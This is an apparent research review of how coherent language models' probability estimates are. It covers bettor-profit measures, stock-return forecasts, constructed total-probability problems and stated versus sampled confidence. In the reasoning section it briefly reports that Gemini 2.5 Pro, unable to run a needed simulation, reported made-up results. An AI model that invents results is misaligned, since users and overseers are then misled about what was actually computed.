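A forecaster can pass every test on two events at a time and still give probabilities that fit no single distribution. Suppose someone gives each of three shares a 0.5 chance of rising tomorrow, and each pair a 0.1 chance of both rising. The answers for any one pair pass every test restricted to that pair, because a valid distribution fits them: both shares rise with probability 0.1, only the first with 0.4, only the second with 0.4, and neither with 0.1.

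The forecasts for the three pairs cannot all be correct. They give each pair only a 20% chance of matching (both shares rising or neither rising), so the three chances sum to 60%. But each share either rises or doesn't, so at least two of the three shares always match, and the chances must therefore sum to at least 100%.

Dragonevskiy's limited bettor, who may combine only a few claims at a time, can miss conflicts like this one. A tester can rule them out only by considering bets on all the questions together.

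### Searching for the best set of bets

The tester starts by listing the most specific outcomes that the questions can distinguish. For example, if the questions ask whether each of three shares will rise, there are eight outcomes. The tester then makes a table with a row for each event and a column for each outcome, and writes 1 where the outcome makes the event happen and 0 where it doesn't.

A bettor now chooses a stake for every event, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. If the forecaster's probability for event i is pᵢ and the stake is bᵢ, the bet earns bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) in outcome j, where Mᵢⱼ is the 1 or 0 in the table. Adding these amounts down a column gives the total profit in that outcome, and the worst column gives the profit the bettor can count on. The measure of incoherence is the best such guarantee when the stakes, ignoring their signs, total at most 1:

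the maximum over b of the minimum over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear limits. Standard software solves it in time polynomial in the number of events and outcomes. By de Finetti's theorem, the answer is zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent. (Testing coherence is still hard in general, because the number of outcomes can double with every question.)

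In the example of the three shares, the bettor's best plan is to stake 1/6 on each of the six events, selling tickets on the single shares and buying tickets on the pairs. The sales bring in 1.5/6 and the purchases cost 0.3/6, which leaves the bettor with 0.2. The bettor then pays out a net 1/6 if one or two shares rise, and nothing if none or all three rise. The guaranteed profit is therefore 0.2 − 1/6, or about 0.033.

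The same number is also the distance from the forecasts to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any single answer. In the example, changing every answer by 0.033, to 0.467 for each share and 0.133 for each pair, makes the whole set coherent, and no smaller change would.

The guaranteed profit can't be larger than this distance. If the distance is δ, some coherent forecast differs from the stated one by at most δ on every event. Averaged under that coherent forecast's distribution, each bet earns at most δ times its stake, so all the bets together earn at most δ, and the guaranteed profit can't exceed this average. The minimax theorem implies that the bettor can always reach δ, because it lets us treat the problem as a game and swap the order of play. An opponent first picks a coherent forecast, and the bettor then puts the whole stake on the event where it differs most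 from the stated price. The opponent does best by picking the forecast whose largest difference is smallest, and that difference is δ. Dragonevskiy credits this equivalence between profit and distance to Mark Schervish and colleagues (2002) and to Glauber De Bona and Marcelo Finger (2015).

Andrews and Sarkar give an example from their tests on stock returns. They divide the range of possible returns into four bins, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Three of one model's answers conflict:

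| Event | Below −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 or more | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4000 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3833 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8167 |

The first two probabilities sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow event and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel in every column, and the bettor keeps 0.0334/3, or about 0.0111. Equivalently, the closest coherent forecast raises the first two answers by 0.0111 and lowers the third by the same amount, to about 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056.

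### Andrews's wider proposal

The test applies a method that Andrews proposes for evaluating AI systems with representation theorems. Under such a theorem, behaviour obeys certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective could explain it. De Finetti's theorem is the one for probabilities. The method requires only the model's own responses, and if they pass, no further test of the same responses can find them irrational in the relevant sense.

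Andrews also applies the idea to preferences. Suppose a shopper buys basket X when basket Y would have cost no more, and on another day, at different prices, buys Y when X would have been cheaper. If the shopper always prefers having more, no consistent ranking of baskets explains both purchases. Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases fits some such ranking exactly when it contains no such conflict, either between two purchases or through a longer chain of them. Chen and colleagues (2023) had already given GPT-3.5 budgets to allocate and found its choices almost perfectly consistent, more so than people's in comparable experiments. Andrews cautions that their study used only two goods and fairly few budgets, and that richer choices might be more revealing.

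A model could pass both tests and still state one set of probabilities while choosing investments as if it believed another. To check for this, Andrews uses a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito (2015), which determines whether a single set of beliefs and a single attitude to risk can explain a series of investments. Testing people this way is laborious because it takes so many questions, but a language model can easily answer thousands of synthetic ones.

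### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar ran the probability version on 100 stock-days, drawing 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date. For each stock-day, a model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. It then gave the probability of each of 14 events, where an event means that the next day's return falls in a particular combination of the four bins (2⁴ − 2 = 14, leaving out the impossible event and the certain one). The model answered each question in a separate session, to imitate users who ask unconnected questions.

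The study sent 365,100 queries to 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. About 95% of the queries went to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Andrews and Sarkar chose it partly because it came out ten days before their sample begins, so its training data can't include the returns.

GPT-OSS-120B was also the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average guaranteed profit against it of 0.0021 per unit staked (95% confidence interval 0.0015 to 0.0027). The average profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6. Rounding can account for at most 0.00005, because the models gave four decimal places. The least coherent model was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average profit against it of 0.199. Making its forecasts coherent would typically require changing at least one of the 14 answers by 20 percentage points.

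Profit varied about a hundredfold, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Much of this contrast comes from the task and the two scales. Nobody can predict the next day's return well, so sensible forecasters all score about equally badly. If returns followed a bell curve, someone who knew only that would expect a Brier score of about 0.205. The Brier score also squares each error and averages over all the answers, so an error of 0.02 adds only 0.0004 to the expected squared error for that answer. Profit, however, depends directly on the largest remaining error.

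It is fairer to compare how well each measure separates the models. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit (the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero), but only 32 differed clearly in Brier score. With a hundred stock-days, a tester can rank models by coherence much more reliably than by accuracy.

The two rankings largely agree, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation between violations of the ten checks and Brier scores on questions from forecasting websites was lower, at 0.62, though the two figures are different kinds of correlation. Using stock returns probably makes the rankings agree more closely. When all the models have access to the same base rates and little else helps them predict the outcome, a model loses accuracy mainly by departing from those rates, and erratic departures also make its answers incoherent. On political questions,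 a well-informed model can be more accurate without being more coherent. Some of the 15 models have training data from after the sample dates, and any outcomes they had memorised would improve both measures.

Matta, Naphade and Zou report in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* that widely used methods for estimating a model's confidence systematically violate the conditions for coherent belief, even when their estimates look well calibrated.

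### More links to break

Andrews and Sarkar next asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks at once. They gave it both histories and asked the 14 questions about each stock, plus 16 about combinations such as "stock A falls in the lowest bin and stock B in the highest". Without the combinations, the profit from the two sets of 14 together equals the larger of the two separate profits, because any distribution for one stock is compatible with any distribution for the other. Adding the 16 combinations raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the original test. Questions that linked returns on several days had a similar effect.

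A larger set of questions gives a bettor more opportunities, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Each set contained the probabilities of one stock's four bins and of four combinations of those bins with the other stock's. In the "linked" sets, the four combinations made up one whole bin, so their probabilities had to sum to that bin's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, each combination belonged to a different bin, so this constraint did not apply. The bettor's profit was 0.001 higher on the linked sets than on the dispersed sets, and 0.002 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

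The model's answers about combinations don't match its answers about single bins, and testing a linked set of questions reveals the mismatch. This doesn't mean that the model reasons less coherently when questions have richer links, because it answered each question in a separate session, with no information about which others the tester would combine with it.

### Changes to the prompt

With the same 14 events, the wording and grouping of the questions changed GPT-OSS-120B's coherence considerably:

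| Change to the original test | Effect on profit |
|---|---|
| Prompt states how many of the 60 returns fell in each bin | lower |
| Prompt tells the model to count them, then apply judgment | much higher |
| Prompt names the company | slightly higher |
| Prompt names the company and adds a news headline | much higher |
| An event and its complement in one query | lower |
| Two events in one query, neither containing the other | higher |
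| All 14 events in one query | almost zero |
| Average of up to five answers to each question | slightly lower |

Averaging helped little because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Its incoherence therefore mostly persists across runs, at least when the wording stays the same. By contrast, averaging ten runs removed 42% of GPT-5.1's mean squared gap on exclusive outcomes.

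The published example suggests that these stable errors come from miscounting. The prompt lists 60 past returns, and the three probabilities, 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model apparently counted the days in each range and reported the share. But the first two counts add up to 47, not 49, so at least one of the three is wrong.

This inference rests on three numbers, but it would explain several rows of the table. A model that counts will repeat its answers almost exactly. It will make fewer mistakes if the prompt supplies the counts, and it can reuse one tally if all 14 events appear together. Telling it to adjust the counts by judgment, or giving it a headline to interpret, makes it depart from the tally, possibly in a different way each session.

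If so, the study is weaker evidence about forecasting in general than its size suggests. Shares of a fixed list of past days are coherent whenever the counting is right, as with the forecaster who imagined 1,000 elections, but questions about a treaty or a coup have no such list. GPT-OSS-120B may also have outperformed newer and stronger models because it followed the tally more closely, or because the providers' default settings gave some of those models less time to reason.

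Andrews and Sarkar also asked for the return on a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, conditional on the stock still being listed. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, three to four times the next-day figure.

### A phone battery at 70%

The most striking increases in profit came from irrelevant remarks. Andrews and Sarkar inserted one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, and most of them raised the profit significantly, in the worst cases about tenfold. The person might mention having had coffee that morning, being scared about the stock, having a tenth of their savings in the company, or having a phone battery at 70%. The notes that raised profit most were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and one in which the person claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70%.

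Some of these remarks could be evidence, since an optimistic investor may have relevant information. But all 14 questions carried the same note, so a model that treated it as evidence should have moved its answers consistently, with higher chances of a rise matched by lower chances of a fall.

A slight pull towards the number in the note would be enough to produce a tenfold increase. Suppose a coherent model moves every answer 5% of the way towards 0.7. Its probabilities for the four bins then sum to 0.95 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 1.09 instead of 1. Selling a quarter of a ticket on each bin guarantees a profit of 0.0225, about ten times GPT-OSS-120B's original average. This calculation doesn't cover the remarks without numbers, and nobody has yet explained why mentioning coffee would affect the answers.

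All these results come from one model. It is unknown whether remarks disturb other models as much, or whether the ranking of the 15 models would stay the same if coffee were mentioned.

### Separate and joint questions on world events

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), which tested other models on a different subject, found fewer violations within a single conversation, supporting the finding about joint questions. The researchers recorded only whether a violation occurred, arguing that its size means little because a bettor can multiply the stakes at will. Capping the total stake, as Andrews and Sarkar do, solves this problem and allows a rough comparison. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. These sum to 123%, so a bettor could have guaranteed a profit of 0.115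 per unit staked, more than 50 times GPT-OSS-120B's average on stocks. Qwen 2.5 32B gave 20% and 90%, a profit of 0.05, and Gemma 4 31B gave 15% and 80%, a profit of 0.025. The researchers picked these pairs as examples of violations, so they are not typical. Still, they suggest that the small profits on stock returns may not carry over to world events.

Rewording a question also produced conflicts. Gemini gave a 3% chance that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". Another pair, which asked whether courts would "block" or "strike down" restrictions on postal ballots, was a less fair test because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen's answers of 70% for "block" and 60% for "strike down" are therefore sensible. Gemini and Gemma gave "strike down"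 the higher probability, which is wrong whether the two phrases mean the same thing or "strike down" is stricter.

Andrews and Sarkar listed all 14 events in one query, so the model could choose all its numbers together. In the other study, the questions came one after another, so the model could only fit each new answer to those it had already given.

Asking about events in the same query doesn't by itself improve coherence, though. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when a query paired an event with its complement, but less coherent when the paired events had no simple logical link. Users rarely know which related questions to add, so Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to think through related events before answering a question about one event.

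### Pairs of statements inside the model

A tester can check probabilities drawn from a model's internal activity as well as those in its written answers. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) did this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from that activity. For each statement, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", a probe gave probabilities that the model treats it as true, false or neither. The researchers tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions.

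They tested two statements, P and x, together with the conditional "Given x, P". On the logic they adopt, the conditional is neither true nor false when x is false, much like a bet that is off. Otherwise it has the same status as P. One distribution can fit all three sets of probabilities exactly when four conditions hold:

- The conditional is no more likely to be true than P is.
- The conditional is no more likely to be false than P is.
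- The conditional is at least as likely to be "neither" as x is to be false.
- The conditional is no more likely to be "neither" than the sum of P's chance of being "neither" and x's chance of being false.

For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs met all four conditions, but the violations were mostly small. To reach the nearest coherent set, the nine probabilities typically had to change by 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medical treatments and 6.2 for word definitions.

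These findings fit together because the conditions allow only a narrow range of probabilities when a model is confident. If P has probabilities of 0.97 for true, 0.01 for false and 0.02 for neither, and x has a 0.01 chance of being false, the conditional's chance of being true must lie between 0.96 and 0.97, so readings of 0.95 and 0.98 both fail. Since the researchers trained separate probes for statements and conditionals, some of the misfit may also come from the probes rather than the model.

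The test has the same limitation as the three shares. It checks only whether each pair of statements fits some distribution, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that a single distribution fits a model's views on all the cities. Its distances also can't be compared with Andrews and Sarkar's profits, because a distance is the root mean square of the changes to nine numbers, while a profit uses the largest change.

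### Reading a profit figure

The bettor's profit depends on which events the tester includes. Adding an event can raise the profit but never lower it, since the bettor can ignore the new ticket. A bettor who makes 0.002 against a model on 14 events may make much more on 44, without any change in the model's answers. Profits against two models are therefore comparable only if both models answered the same questions, as the 15 models did.

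The cap on stakes also makes violations that involve many events look small. Two complementary events whose probabilities total 1.2 yield a profit of 0.1. Ten exclusive outcomes with the same total yield only 0.02, because the bettor must spread the stake over ten tickets. Since the profit equals the largest remaining error, it also doesn't distinguish one bad answer from several equally bad ones.

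A profit near zero can also come from unwarranted certainty. Dragonevskiy found this when checking small models on yes-or-no questions in a single format. Qwen2.5-7B had almost no measured incoherence, but it was nearly certain of almost every answer, including answers about made-up people and objects. SmolLM3-3B was more confident about real facts than about fictional ones, as it should be. Dragonevskiy therefore also reports how certain a model's answers are, on a scale from 0 for an answer of 50% to 1 for complete certainty. A high value throughout on questions that a model cannot answer is a sign that its low profit reflects dogmatism.

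## Tests on problems with a known true probability

A betting audit can't distinguish a dogmatic model from a well-informed one. Knowing the outcome only partly solves this, because if a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and it rains, the correct probability given the evidence may still have been 0.4 or 0.95. In a constructed problem, the tester invents both the evidence and the rules that produced it, and so can calculate the correct probability. The tester can then measure, on the same item, whether a model's answers are consistent with each other and how far each one is from the correct probability.

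### Two routes to one probability

Potash uses constructed problems to test the law of total probability. In one, a fictional textile plant may close by the end of the year. The prompt states that 30% of claims like this are true, that 65% of news sources are careful and right 85% of the time, and that the rest are careless and right 55% of the time. It also lists how often each source has been right before. Two sources report that the plant won't close, and a third reports that it will.

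The prompt doesn't reveal whether the Gazette is careful. Given all the records and reports, the chance that it is careful is 0.258. Without the Gazette's report, the odds of closure would be about 0.73 to 1. A careful source denies a true claim 15% of the time and a false one 85% of the time, so if the Gazette is careful, its report multiplies the odds by 0.15/0.85, and the probability of closure is 0.114. If it is careless, the factor is 0.45/0.55 and the probability is 0.374. The overall chance of closure is therefore

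0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

In separate sessions, a model estimates five probabilities for this item: that the plant will close, that the Gazette is careful, that it is careless, and that the plant will close in each of those two cases. The first estimate should equal the sum of the last two, each weighted by the estimated probability of its case.

Suppose a model gives closure a probability of 0.35 when asked directly. It also gives a 0.3 chance that the Gazette is careful, in which case it puts closure at 0.1, and a 0.7 chance that the Gazette is careless, in which case it puts closure at 0.4. The weighted sum is 0.03 + 0.28 = 0.31. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The direct answer has log-odds of −0.62 and the weighted sum −0.80, so the gap is 0.18. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points, but a move from 1% to 2% is about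 as large in log-odds as one from 33% to 50%.

Because we know the true log-odds are −0.81, we can also tell which answer is less accurate. The direct answer is off by 0.20 in log-odds and the weighted sum by only 0.01. Another model might also say 0.35 directly, but assign 0.2 and 0.8 to the Gazette chances and 0.15 and 0.4 to the closure chances. Its weighted sum is then also 0.35, so its answers are coherent, but both are off by 0.20 in log-odds.

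Some systematic distortions hardly affect the gap. If a model moved every answer a sixth of the way towards 50%, as in the human noise models with d = 1/12, its direct answer about the plant would be 0.339 and its weighted sum 0.330. The direct answer would differ from the true probability by 0.15 log-odds, but from the weighted sum by only 0.04.

### Four kinds of problem

One of the four kinds of problem in the test involves unreliable news sources. In another, the model gets an inspection log for a faulty pump and estimates the probability that the pump will fail within 30 days. The hidden variable is which of three faults the pump has.

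A third kind adapts claims from HoVer, a collection of claims that take several facts to verify. Potash had a language model split each claim into sub-claims and replace the real names so that models couldn't answer from memory. The novelist Don DeLillo, for example, became Corwin Ashby. Sources of varying reliability report on the sub-claims, and the tested model judges whether the whole claim is true. The hidden variable is either how reliable a source is or whether the sub-claim linking the others is true. In the second case, the whole claim is false whenever the link is false, so the weighted sum has only one term above zero and the test reduces to the product rule.

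The fourth kind asks what would happen if someone intervened. In one item, a laboratory has tested 500 batteries after slow or fast charging:

| Production line | Slow charging: kept capacity | Fast charging: kept capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Older (221 batteries) | 22 of 108 | 20 of 113 |
| Newer (279 batteries) | 182 of 233 | 31 of 46 |

Of the 341 batteries charged slowly, 204 (60%) kept their capacity. But technicians used slow charging mostly on newer batteries, which do better anyway. If they charged a random battery slowly, its chance of keeping its capacity would be 0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 0.526. This sum weights each line's rate under slow charging by the line's share of all 500 batteries. It assumes, as the prompt instructs, that nothing else affected both the choice of charging and the result. The test compares the model's direct answer about this intervention with the same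 sum computed from its other answers.

The first three kinds also have a verbal version, which replaces the stated probabilities with phrases such as "most sources are careful". This version can still test coherence, because the answers should agree with each other whatever probabilities the model assigns to the phrases.

### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

To tell random variation from persistent incoherence, Potash asks some questions in three wordings, which begin "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

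Suppose an item's gap is μ on average, and each wording adds an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². The average of the three gaps then has mean μ and variance σ²/3, so its expected square is μ² + σ²/3. The tester can estimate σ² from how much the three gaps differ, since μ is the same in all of them. Subtracting a third of that estimate from the squared average gives an estimate of μ². Potash averages these estimates over 83 comparisons and takes the square root to get the typical size of the persistent gap.

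The correction matters because a model with rewording noise of 0.5 and no persistent incoherence would still have averages over three wordings with a typical size of √(0.25/3), or 0.29.

In the results below, the mean gap comes from 90 items in a single wording, and the last column gives the average length of each model's reasoning before answering.

| Model | Mean gap (log-odds) | Mean gap (points) | Rewording noise | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
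|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0–0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0–0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0–0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

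GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean gap and nearly the same noise, but different persistent gaps. Potash concludes that GLM's answers are mostly unstable, so averaging several would help, whereas Gemini's judgments are inconsistent and asking again would not fix them. The estimates differ in that direction, but their intervals overlap a lot. Even for Gemini, noise makes up about three quarters of the squared gap in a single wording (0.25 out of 0.25 + 0.08), so averaging would help there too.

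DeepSeek's persistent gap is larger than its mean gap because squaring gives extra weight to large gaps. Its median gap is only 0.013, so the model is almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few.

Most of the persistent incoherence varies from item to item, so a fixed correction to a model's direct answers would not remove it. The average bias across items is small and differs in direction between models. Haiku's direct answers were above its weighted sums by 0.14 on average, and Gemini's were below by 0.11. On the HoVer claims, which are conjunctions, Haiku's bias resembles the human tendency to overrate conjunctions, but Gemini's is the opposite.

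The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. Potash is the only author, and no one seems to have repeated the test. The models were compared on 95 items (the 90, plus five about interventions). After a correction for making many comparisons, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but not clearly more coherent than DeepSeek. The models also ran at different reasoning settings. Grok ran at low effort to save money, GLM and DeepSeek ran at high because they have no medium setting, and the others ran at medium, which each company defines for itself. There are no human answers to the same items.

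Potash also kept only items in which the event and the hidden states have true probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. This makes the test harder to pass by accident, since a model that gives an event almost no chance in every case will be coherent whatever probabilities it assigns to the hidden variable. But this restriction excludes rare events such as dam failures, where a gap of one percentage point may matter most.

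### Where the gaps arise

When a model gives a probability to each hidden state in a separate session, the probabilities typically sum to within 2 points of 100%. Rescaling them to sum to exactly 100% lowers the mean gaps by at most 0.07. But on lists of real-world outcomes, GPT-5.1's sums were typically off by 35 points or more. One likely reason for the difference is that every session in these problems contains the same records and the same list of states, whereas a model forecasting real events may find different evidence each time.

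The models also did well on the intervention questions, though DeepSeek and GLM each made one error, on the same item. DeepSeek gave slowly charged batteries a 0.6735 chance of keeping their capacity, which is the share that did so among batteries technicians had chosen to charge slowly (132 of 196). Its answers to the other questions implied 0.605, the correct figure if a random battery is charged slowly.

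For the other problems, the gaps depend on the subject and on whether the prompt gives numbers:

| Problem | Lowest mean gap of the seven models | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump faults, numbers | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| News sources, numbers | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.055 |
| Pump faults, words | 0.044 | 0.086 | 0.275 |
| Linked claims, numbers | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.376 |
| News sources, words | 0.078 | 0.224 | 0.382 |
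| Linked claims, words | 0.164 | 0.368 | 0.798 |

Gaps are larger with verbal evidence in all three kinds of problem. A model might take "usually" to mean 70% in one session and 85% in another, so its answers would differ even if it calculated perfectly. But linked claims produce sizeable gaps even when every number is stated, so a long chain of inference seems to be a separate difficulty. Gaps are largest when linked claims are combined with verbal evidence, especially for Haiku (0.80) and Gemini (0.64).

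Medical diagnosis is closer to how people might use such probabilities. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. The tasks used patient records on heart disease and diabetes, and an expert's probability models of fever and crying in children. They tested the same law by withholding one fact about each patient and treating its possible values as the hidden states. For the patient records, they calculated true rates from groups of at least 100 similar patients.

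Yamin and colleagues compared the models with a conventional statistical program that had learned from the true rates. The program made separate predictions with and without the missing fact, so it could be incoherent too. The language models' gaps were typically much larger than the program's, and no model was consistently the most coherent. They divided each gap by the stated probability, which makes small errors about unlikely conditions look large. For example, a gap of one percentage point on a probability of 2% counts as 50%.

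Yamin and colleagues also asked each model to make a diagnosis in a separate session. If the stated probability expressed everything the model had inferred about a patient, also knowing the diagnosis wouldn't help predict whether the patient was ill. In the heart disease task, adding the diagnosis reduced squared error by 16% on average. The models that did well on this test weren't always the ones that obeyed the law of total probability, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

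*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* repeatedly splits populations into smaller groups and combines the groups' estimates using the law of total probability. This design could also show whether finer splits raise the combined estimate, as unpacking an event into its parts raises people's estimates of its probability.

### Reasoning length

The two most coherent models in Potash's test reasoned the least. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning length, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing items within one model avoids those differences, but a hard item can cause both long reasoning and a large gap.

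Comparing the three wordings is a better test, because the model and the item stay the same. Potash checked whether the wording that led to more reasoning also gave a smaller gap. The correlations between reasoning length and gap ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and the interval included zero for every model.

Reasoning did make a large difference in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, which tested models in invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. Each model received the starting probabilities and the exact rules linking classes to results, then chose experiments and updated its probabilities after each one. Without reasoning, all five models drifted far from the correct probabilities, and by the end the probability they gave the true class was more than 30 percentage points below an ideal reasoner's. The three models that supported reasoning came close to the correct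 probabilities when they used it.

The same study checked the models against their own judgments in a game of Twenty Questions about animals. Each model rated how likely every answer would be for each animal, and the study used Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities the model should have reached from these ratings. Reasoning brought all three models closer to these probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

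*Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* likewise finds that extended reasoning greatly improves how well models combine evidence, but only modestly improves how well they choose which evidence to gather.

These results are compatible with Potash's, because every model in that test was already reasoning. Once a model has set up and done the calculation correctly, more text adds little. In the protein task, the models often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of tokens. Reasoning also can't replace a calculation that is too large to do in text. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and reported made-up results. When it was able to run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

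*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures updating by the correlation between how much a model's log-odds change and how much they should change given its own likelihoods. Larger models score higher. But correlation ignores scale, so a model whose log-odds always changed by a tenth of the required amount would get a perfect score despite neglecting most of its evidence.

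### Do larger gaps mean larger errors?

It would be useful if large gaps revealed bad answers, and in all seven models they tended to. Potash found rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 between the size of the gap and the error of the direct answer. On items with gaps above 0.5, direct answers were off by 2.2 to 4.8 times as much as on items with gaps up to 0.1. (For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, only two and four comparisons had gaps that large.)

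This relation is partly arithmetic, because the gap can't exceed the sum of the two routes' errors. If the gap is 0.6, at least one route must be off by 0.3 or more, though it could be either. The gap can also be small when both routes share a large error.

The observed correlations are not much higher than random errors alone would produce. If both routes' errors were independent draws from the same normal distribution on every item, the rank correlation would be about 0.37. The 95% intervals for four of the seven models include that value.

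The mix of items probably explains some of the rest. The correlations pool items with stated numbers, which tend to have small gaps and small errors, with verbal items, which tend to have large ones. The direct answers were off by an average of 0.09 on items with numbers and 0.69 on verbal items. A user can already see that a question is vague, so the gap is useful only if it also identifies the worse answers among equally vague questions. Some of the error on verbal items may not come from the model, because the "true" probability depends on hidden numbers behind words like "usually".

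A large gap is still a good reason to check an answer, but the user can't tell from the gap which route to trust. When the two routes differed by more than 0.5, the weighted sum was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Across all items, the weighted sum was closer in 39% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the model, so breaking a question down usually didn't improve the answer.

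Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found something similar when they compared several ways for a model to update on evidence. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, but updates that broke Bayes' rule often led to better results on the task. They infer that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. If so, calculating exactly from those assumptions reproduces the error. A model's overall judgment may draw on knowledge that its separate estimates leave out, so forcing that judgment to agree with the estimates can make it more coherent but less accurate.

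## Stated, token-level and sampled probabilities compared

Most of the tests so far used probabilities that the models wrote. Measuring the probabilities another way might have given different results, because one model can yield conflicting probabilities for the same answer.

In an invented example, a model correctly answers "Cincinnati" when asked where the director of *Jaws* was born. Asked how likely this answer is to be correct, the model writes 0.95. A researcher then shows it the question and answer and compares its next-token probabilities for "True" and "False", which gives 0.80 for "True". In 16 fresh runs of the original question, the model answers "Cincinnati" nine times, a frequency of 0.56. Software that accepts answers above 0.9 would accept this one by the first measure and reject it by the other two. If the model traded at all these prices, a bettor could buy a ticket on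 Cincinnati for $0.56 and sell it back for $0.95.

### What each number takes for granted

A stated probability is a credence only if the model can estimate its own uncertainty and express it on the right numerical scale. Some evidence suggests that the number reflects something stable. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) collected a model's ratings of its own answers, then had it rate the same answers in a new run. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.63, so one explains about 40% of the variance in the other.

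*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes research suggesting that models form a confidence signal while generating an answer, store it near the answer, and retrieve it when asked how confident they are. But it also cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence point in unrelated directions. A model could therefore have information about its own reliability that does not affect the confidence it states. Small chat models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

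The probability a model assigns to an answer's words has a different problem because one claim can have many wordings. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads". If a model is certain of heads but would use the short form 60% of the time and the long form 40%, neither string gets a probability above 0.6. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings would fix this, but nobody can list them all. Even with one wording per outcome, a text predictor's probabilities reflect what people choose to write about. Newspapers report plane crashes far more often than safe landings, so a good predictor of news stories gives crashes too high a probability.

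Asking "True or False?" about a fixed answer avoids splitting probability among different wordings of that answer. The result still depends on how the question is worded. Much like asking for a stated probability, this method also assumes that the model can judge a given claim.

Sampling frequencies measure a model's credences only if its answers vary in proportion to its uncertainty. This can hold at no more than one temperature, unless the model is certain or evenly split. Suppose the model gives two single-token answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the first answer's probability rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

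Models are also bad at varying their output on request. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) gave models exact probabilities for choosing between two actions in a game. When the probabilities were unequal, the frontier models nearly always chose the likelier action. With a tool that supplied random numbers, they chose the less likely action in 168 to 179 of 960 decisions, close to the expected 166. The experiment tested whether models follow a strategy, and answers to factual questions may vary for other reasons. Still, if the frequency of a model's choices across runs doesn't match a probability stated in the prompt, we can't assume that the frequency of its answers matches an unstated credence.

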